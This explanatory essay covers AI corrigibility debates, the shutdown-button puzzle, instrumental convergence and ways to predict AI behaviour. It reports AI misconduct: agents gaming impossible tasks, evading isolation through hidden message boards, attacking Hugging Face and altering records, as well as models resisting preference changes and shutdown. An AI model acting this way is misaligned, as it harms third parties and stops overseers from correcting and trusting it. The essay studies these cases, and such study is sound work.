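If safety depends on an AI refusing certain actions, its concepts may not have to match ours exactly. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture can fool a classifier, so it evidently doesn't recognise cats the way people do, but it can still be reliable enough on real photographs, including kinds that were not in its training data.

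He compares two tasks. In one, an AI looks at a set of pictures and picks one that contains a cat. In the other, it looks at a set of possible actions and picks one that fits a common-sense reading of its instructions. He thinks that if training works well enough for the first task, it may work for the second, as long as the training examples are accurate and the AI isn't trying to deceive its trainers.

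He also imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where it could do great harm, and differ in a way that allows that harm. Honest people also disagree about unusual cases, and we don't usually distrust them for it.

Carlsmith hopes that an AI would use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest plans and choosing among the rest on other grounds. This requires much less precision than maximising a concept would. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible, because a search for the maximum will exploit any error in the concept.

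The weakness of the comparison is that an image classifier doesn't choose its own pictures, whereas a planner chooses which actions to consider. Suppose an AI's filter wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the AI considers only ten harmful plans, the risk is about 0.1%. If it searches through 100,000 of them and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

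1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

The same arithmetic makes propose-and-check systems effective at finding proofs. Real errors would be less independent than the calculation assumes, and a harmful plan that got through would do damage only if the AI preferred it to the harmless ones. Still, the calculation shows why a filter that works for a chatbot might fail for a system that plans much more extensively. Carlsmith's best answer is to restrict the AI's options so that few harmful plans could work. Restricting them gets harder as AIs become more capable.

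### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith acknowledges the problem of workarounds, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If developers teach an AI not to lie, it may find a way to gain power that doesn't technically involve lying. Adding more rules might only lead it to find another workaround.

Giving a rule the right weight is also hard. In the takeover example, an aversion worth 3 points was enough, but one worth 1 point would not be, because guaranteed success would still be worth 9. But an AI with an absolute ban on lying might become so obsessed with avoiding any chance that a statement could count as a lie that it would be of little use. A rule could also stop working if the AI came to understand the world in very different terms, or if it built another AI that didn't follow the rule.

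Developers can observe an AI safely only while it has no real opportunity to go rogue. At some point it may get one, and its good behaviour in testing then has to carry over the first time. Strange motives make it harder to predict whether it will, and the earlier tests would be misleading if the AI was only pretending to be safe. Carlsmith concedes that his reply offers no extra comfort about either problem.

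Yudkowsky and Soares expect the step from safe to dangerous situations to be enormous, because a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike those in its training. Carlsmith thinks developers could make this step smaller by increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no way to go rogue, then testing it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. He also thinks AIs of intermediate ability could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe, if they followed instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots.

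Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives. He wants that research to give people other options before anyone builds a full superintelligence.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI will stay corrigible

Yudkowsky and Soares published *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* on the book's website before Carlsmith's essay came out. They argue that training an AI to accept correction will probably produce a brittle imitation of corrigibility, which looks right in tests and fails as the AI gets smarter. A model trained on a lot of human text might also just be playing the part of a corrigible AI.

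Their deeper objection is that corrigibility conflicts with intelligence. Solving a hard problem means finding ways around obstacles that nobody anticipated, and a safety rule that makes the task harder is one more obstacle. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve if nobody changes it, so a capable AI has a reason to resist correction whatever its goal. They expect that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would undermine at least one of those qualities.

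*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle. An AI scores outcomes by U₁, which rewards following instructions, until someone presses a button. After that it should use U₂, which rewards shutting down cleanly. If the AI cares only about U₁, it will try to stop anyone from pressing the button. A programmer might therefore give it a combined score:

V = U₁ if nobody presses the button, and U₂ if somebody does.

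If the AI expects 10 points from working and 6 from shutting down, it gains 4 points by keeping people away from the button. The programmer could rescale U₂ so that shutting down is also worth 10, which removes the incentive for the moment. But if the work then goes badly and the AI's expected score from working drops to 7, it gains 3 points by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

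MIRI held workshops on the puzzle with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a good solution. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an early draft of the website said the intuitions from this work were the real reason the authors were particularly confident that the problem is hard. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the world has put far less effort into the puzzle than into string theory, so a few failed workshops are only modest evidence that it is hard.

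The puzzle also assumes an AI that maximises a score for outcomes. Carlsmith suspects that corrigibility will take a different form, and that work building on Yudkowsky's has focused too much on maximisers. If he is right, the failed solutions have little bearing on an AI that simply rejects certain actions. The point about obstacles is harder for him to answer, because he also wants AIs that pursue long-term results tenaciously when told to. Such an AI would have to find inventive ways around every obstacle except those its overseers put there.

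Experiments haven't settled the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences in a 2024 study, as they would have predicted. Palisade Research also reported that an AI had sabotaged a shutdown button, but a commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* says that Neel Nanda looked into it and found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do.

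Some researchers would avoid the conflict by making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Max Harms argues that an AI with other aims, such as improving the world, will always have some reason to resist shutdown. But Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, reports Harms as saying that essentially nobody has tested the idea in practice. One of Carlsmith's commenters favours the approach because an AI that roughly wanted to keep people in control might help them correct its remaining flaws. Small errors would then shrink over time, the opposite of what fragility of value predicts. However, an AI that accepts changes to its values could accept one that makes it less corrigible, and might then resist being changed back.

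Carlsmith points out that nobody has given a good argument for the "fragility of corrigibility", the claim that a slight error in an AI's rules would probably lead it to seek power in disastrous ways. Without such an argument, the four-step argument doesn't justify being nearly certain of disaster, though a much smaller chance would still be alarming.

### How the design of the system matters

Carlsmith's reply is strongest for an AI developed from today's LLMs. Such a system would understand what it means to follow instructions early in training, and developers could compare it with similar models they had already studied. A brain-like AGI or an agent trained mostly on its own experience might develop strong motives before it learned the human concepts its developers wanted it to care about.

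His plan to test each AI at a fixed level of ability also requires time. If Byrnes is right that a new design could go from its first impressive version to superintelligence in less than two years, developers would have few intermediate systems to test or ask for help.

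## Predicting the behaviour of an unfamiliar system

Testing an AI while it can do little harm is useful only if people can predict from the tests how it will behave later. People usually predict what others will do from their beliefs and goals. If Anna wants to get home and believes that the last train leaves at eleven, she will probably leave the party before then. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with the design stance, in which people predict what a thing will do from how it works. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, without supposing that it wants to wake her.

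Dennett also applied the intentional stance to machines. The easiest way to predict a strong chess program is to assume it wants to win and look for its best move, because tracing its calculations would take far too long. This works as long as the program plays well, but if a bug causes an absurd move, only the program's design can explain it.

A system with an unfamiliar mechanism can still be predictable from its beliefs and goals. Carlsmith points out that human behaviour also comes from a tangle of circuits and rules of thumb, so an AI isn't alien just because its behaviour does too. He thinks we should look at how the system behaves as a whole.

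### Four methods of prediction

One method is to treat the AI as a human-like character and ask what that character would do. This is a version of the intentional stance that attributes human beliefs and goals to the system, and the persona selection model gives a reason to expect it to work for LLMs. The method assumes that the system learned its behaviour largely from human text and that the observer has identified the right character. It can fail when reward has altered the character, or when the system faces a situation that no person has ever faced. It also makes behaviour too easy to explain after the fact, because human writing contains a character to fit almost anything a system might do.

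Another method is to ask what the training rewarded. This method starts from the system's design but usually leads to a claim about its goals. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, for example, Byrnes argues that an AI whose objective is to make a person happy might forcibly drug them. The method assumes that reward explains most of the behaviour, and that the observer knows what the training rewarded in practice, which may differ from what the developers intended.

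Predicting a system's behaviour from its training is difficult because many goals earn the same reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching the cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. It might learn to seek the cheese, or it might just learn to head for that corner. Both earn the same reward, so nobody can tell which it has learned until someone moves the cheese.

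The most common method is to extrapolate from tests of earlier systems. This assumes that the next system and its circumstances will be similar enough to those already tested, but it doesn't require a theory of the AI's goals. Byrnes thinks people make this assumption too easily. The term "AI" covers route-finding algorithms, MuZero and LLMs, and he says that expecting a brain-like AGI to resemble an LLM because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a person because both are animals. Extrapolation may work very well between versions of a chatbot but fail completely for a new design.

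### What almost any goal would require

The remaining method of predicting an AI's behaviour doesn't require knowing its goal. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to prove theorems would both benefit from more computing power and information, and neither could continue if someone switched it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described drives of this kind in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the idea.

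Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety research, has given the example of a robot that must push boxes to a finish line while a person holds a remote control with a stop button. A simple search for the highest-scoring actions finds that the robot can score higher by running the person over, because nobody can then press the button. The robot doesn't need to dislike people, or even to have learned anything, to behave this way.

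A small calculation shows why many goals might have this effect. Imagine that an AI can reach 99 possible outcomes if it stays on and only one if it shuts down. If its goal ranks all 100 outcomes at random, the chance that its favourite requires staying on is

99 / (99 + 1) = 99%.

But developers don't choose goals at random, and they could try to train an AI to rank a clean shutdown first. The method also assumes that the AI plans for future outcomes and that its other motives don't rule out the steps that would help it achieve them. A system that only predicts text, or one that reliably refuses certain actions, might not seek resources. Even when the assumptions hold, the prediction is vague. We could expect a capable planner to seek more access to computers without knowing when it would act or what it would do first.

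This is again Dennett's intentional stance, but with almost nothing specified about the goal. Of these methods, it therefore depends least on the AI resembling a person or an LLM, and its predictions are the least detailed.

### How well people predict language models

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people extrapolate from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how an LLM had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

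For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed consistent patterns that a small language model could learn to predict fairly well. But LLMs' performance didn't always fit those patterns. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked players' positions in one football puzzle but failed a puzzle with very similar wording. Participants who had seen it solve the first became more confident that it would solve the second.

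To compare models, the researchers scored people's confidence, b, with the formula

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets how much wrong answers count. They then rescaled the average so that a perfect score is 1. A user with these priorities should rely on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, the threshold is 50%, and if α is 99, it is 99%.

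At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models, 0.569. At 99%, it had the lowest, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. That difference is small, and the confidence figures were the small language model's estimates of what people would think. The low scores across all eight models are more striking. Someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.5 at either threshold. People's estimated expectations of GPT-4 were therefore only slightly better than that at the 50% threshold, where mistakes mattered less, and worse at 99%, where they mattered more.

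As a result, a more capable model can be less reliable in practice. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and users realise this and ask it only arithmetic questions. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and users assume it can do all three. If they ask it equal numbers of each kind of question, it gets a third wrong, while the weaker model makes no mistakes.

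The models in the study are now old, and the researchers note that people's expectations may change as they become more familiar with LLMs. But newer work suggests that some of the difficulty remains. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) finds that people and LLMs differ sharply in which generalisations about language they make readily. The people in its experiments easily extended a pattern based purely on form. If LLMs extend patterns differently even in language, where they have been trained on so much human data, an analogy with people could fail elsewhere too.

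Testing a model on similar tasks is of limited help in predicting how well it will do on a new one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) finds that an LLM's success at predicting some facts in a dataset often doesn't carry over to other facts in the same dataset. For example, a model might use survey data to predict people's incomes well but their commuting times badly. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide. Within many tasks, however, models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities, so their confidence in individual answers was still useful.

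Models aren't much better at describing how they will behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. On its measure of how well the two matched, a model's answers about itself scored +0.24, while other models' answers about themselves scored +0.35 when used to predict that same model. The models' answers seem to reflect some knowledge of how AI behaves in general but very little knowledge of the individual model. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour. A system with a new design might do even worse, because if it had been trained on a lot of text about LLMs, it could describe an LLM when asked about itself.

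The most encouraging evidence that an AI's behaviour can be predicted from its beliefs comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). The researchers inferred a model's beliefs from some of its responses and used them to predict others. For example, a model that gives an event a 70% chance should accept a bet that breaks even at 60% and refuse one that breaks even at 80%. When the researchers tested kinds of instruction and subject areas that they had left out when fitting their method, their predictions were significantly less accurate for less capable models. This is some reason to hope that more capable systems will be easier to predict from their beliefs. But the intentional stance relies on a system's goals as well as its beliefs, and the tests provide much less evidence about what an AI would pursue if nobody gave it a decision to make.

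### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why they did it. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

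Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to pass by cheating. They had worked out how to get the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't included that check. According to METR's report, the agents' main motive for attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

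The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. These conclusions rest partly on the agents' written reasoning, which was so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

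None of the four methods would have predicted the whole episode. Asking what the training rewarded comes closest to predicting the motive. If training rewards an agent for satisfying a scorer, an agent with an impossible task has a reason to study the scorer and little reason to submit an answer it expects the scorer to reject. But if each agent's reward depended only on its own task, we wouldn't expect it to sacrifice that task for the group.

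METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. It would like future investigations to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforce such misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until someone investigates this for the Hugging Face attack, the reward-based explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

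Someone who thought of the agents as helpful, honest assistants would have expected them to refuse. At least one did refuse, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes its reasoning that the activity was malicious. The others still behaved like humans in some ways. Ajeya Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that agents pressed one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way". Imagining a loyal member of a cheating ring would have predicted their behaviour better than imagining a helpful assistant, but it is much easier to choose that character after the event.

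Instrumental convergence fits the agents' search for information and access, since both would help with almost any task that used the same scorer. It fits less well with agents ending their own runs early, unless they cared more about a shared goal than about their own scores. Instrumental convergence might also lead us to expect the agents to hide from people. They did look for ways to alter the records of their work, but in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the scorer rather than people.

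Someone extrapolating from earlier cases would have predicted cheating, but on a much smaller scale. According to Cotra, one of the investigators, the typical publicly known case from six months earlier involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Even after the attack became public, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answers. She was also surprised by how much the agents communicated, their willingness to help one another, and their efforts to alter records. OpenAI had more evidence than outsiders did. It later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so a thorough search of its records might have given some warning.

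Tests of single agents can be especially misleading about groups. Suppose only one agent in 1,000 would start such a scheme, but nine in ten would join one that had already begun. Tests on isolated agents would find misbehaviour in 0.1% of cases. If 1,200 agents could communicate, the chance that at least one would start the scheme is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and most of the others would then follow. These figures are invented, but the pattern is similar to what happened. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

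### Which safety evidence would survive a change of design

The Hugging Face agents were LLMs, yet extrapolation from earlier LLMs still failed to predict much of their behaviour. A new design would make prediction harder, but some of today's evidence would still be useful. Each kind of evidence depends on the new system resembling an LLM in particular ways. The table gives rough judgements for three possible changes.

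| Evidence from today's LLMs | Resemblance it depends on | Same training, but a network without attention | Same network, but far more reinforcement learning | A new kind of learner with little human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly conduct | Data and objective | Probably survives | Weaker where unfriendly conduct earns more reward | Mostly lost |
| Readable reasoning | Medium of reasoning | Survives if hard problems still require written steps | Weaker if words lose their usual meanings | Mostly lost, unless developers add a reliable way to report its reasoning |
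| Interpretability findings | Architecture for the tools; data and objective for the concepts they find | Concepts probably survive, but tools may need changes | Tools survive, but researchers must check the findings again | Findings mostly lost, but some general methods survive |
| Capability trends | Overall system and the tasks used to test it | Probably survive | Survive best on tasks that software can check | Disputed |

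An LLM seems to get its character mainly from its data and training, so friendly conduct would probably survive a change of architecture. Carlsmith counts the good behaviour of current models as evidence about later ones, whereas Byrnes doesn't think Claude's niceness is evidence either way about the more powerful AI he expects. Both could be right, because Byrnes is describing a different kind of learner.

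Interpretability is harder to judge. Researchers often find concepts in LLMs that people recognise, but Carlsmith warns of serious selection effects in this evidence. Interpretability tools can also depend on the system's design. The method that found the word "spider" in Claude's activity needs an output vocabulary, which a JEPA planner doesn't have. Researchers could still change the planner's representations and observe the effect on its actions, but they would have to work out what the representations meant without a list of words.

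### Aeroplanes, rockets and the trend in capabilities

In the early 2026 interview, Byrnes endorsed a comparison of LLMs to aeroplanes, which fly very well but only where there is air for their wings to push against. The AI he expects is more like a rocket, which can travel through space because it doesn't need air. He added that expertise in aeroplanes doesn't necessarily help someone build a better rocket.

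Research towards a new kind of AI might not improve LLMs, just as a heat-resistant tile might be an important step towards a spacecraft but wouldn't improve an airliner. Byrnes is therefore worried about obscure AI research that people dismiss because it doesn't make LLMs work better. If he is right, LLM benchmarks could miss most of the progress towards the next paradigm.

Alexander gives the opposite advice in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He thinks extrapolating from LLM scaling is the best way to forecast AI progress, even if AGI needs a new paradigm. He expects that paradigm to continue from where LLMs stop, at the same rate and with little delay. He thinks past paradigms helped by letting scaling continue once an older one could no longer turn it efficiently into better results.

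Suppose AI can now complete 40-hour tasks half the time, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest. In a year, it would reach about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If companies lost four months while switching to a new paradigm, it would reach about 190 hours instead. On Alexander's view, the switch would only delay the predicted progress, while on Byrnes's view, the trend would help little in predicting when a system that learns as people do will arrive.

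The history of AI only partly supports Alexander. Language models kept learning from human text when transformers replaced recurrent networks and when developers later added long written reasoning, so those changes are weak evidence about what would happen if developers replaced imitation with a different way of learning. His advice is also about capabilities, which could continue to follow the trend even if the new systems behaved very differently. If the new paradigm started where LLMs stopped, its systems would already be about as capable as the best LLMs when people began learning how they behave.
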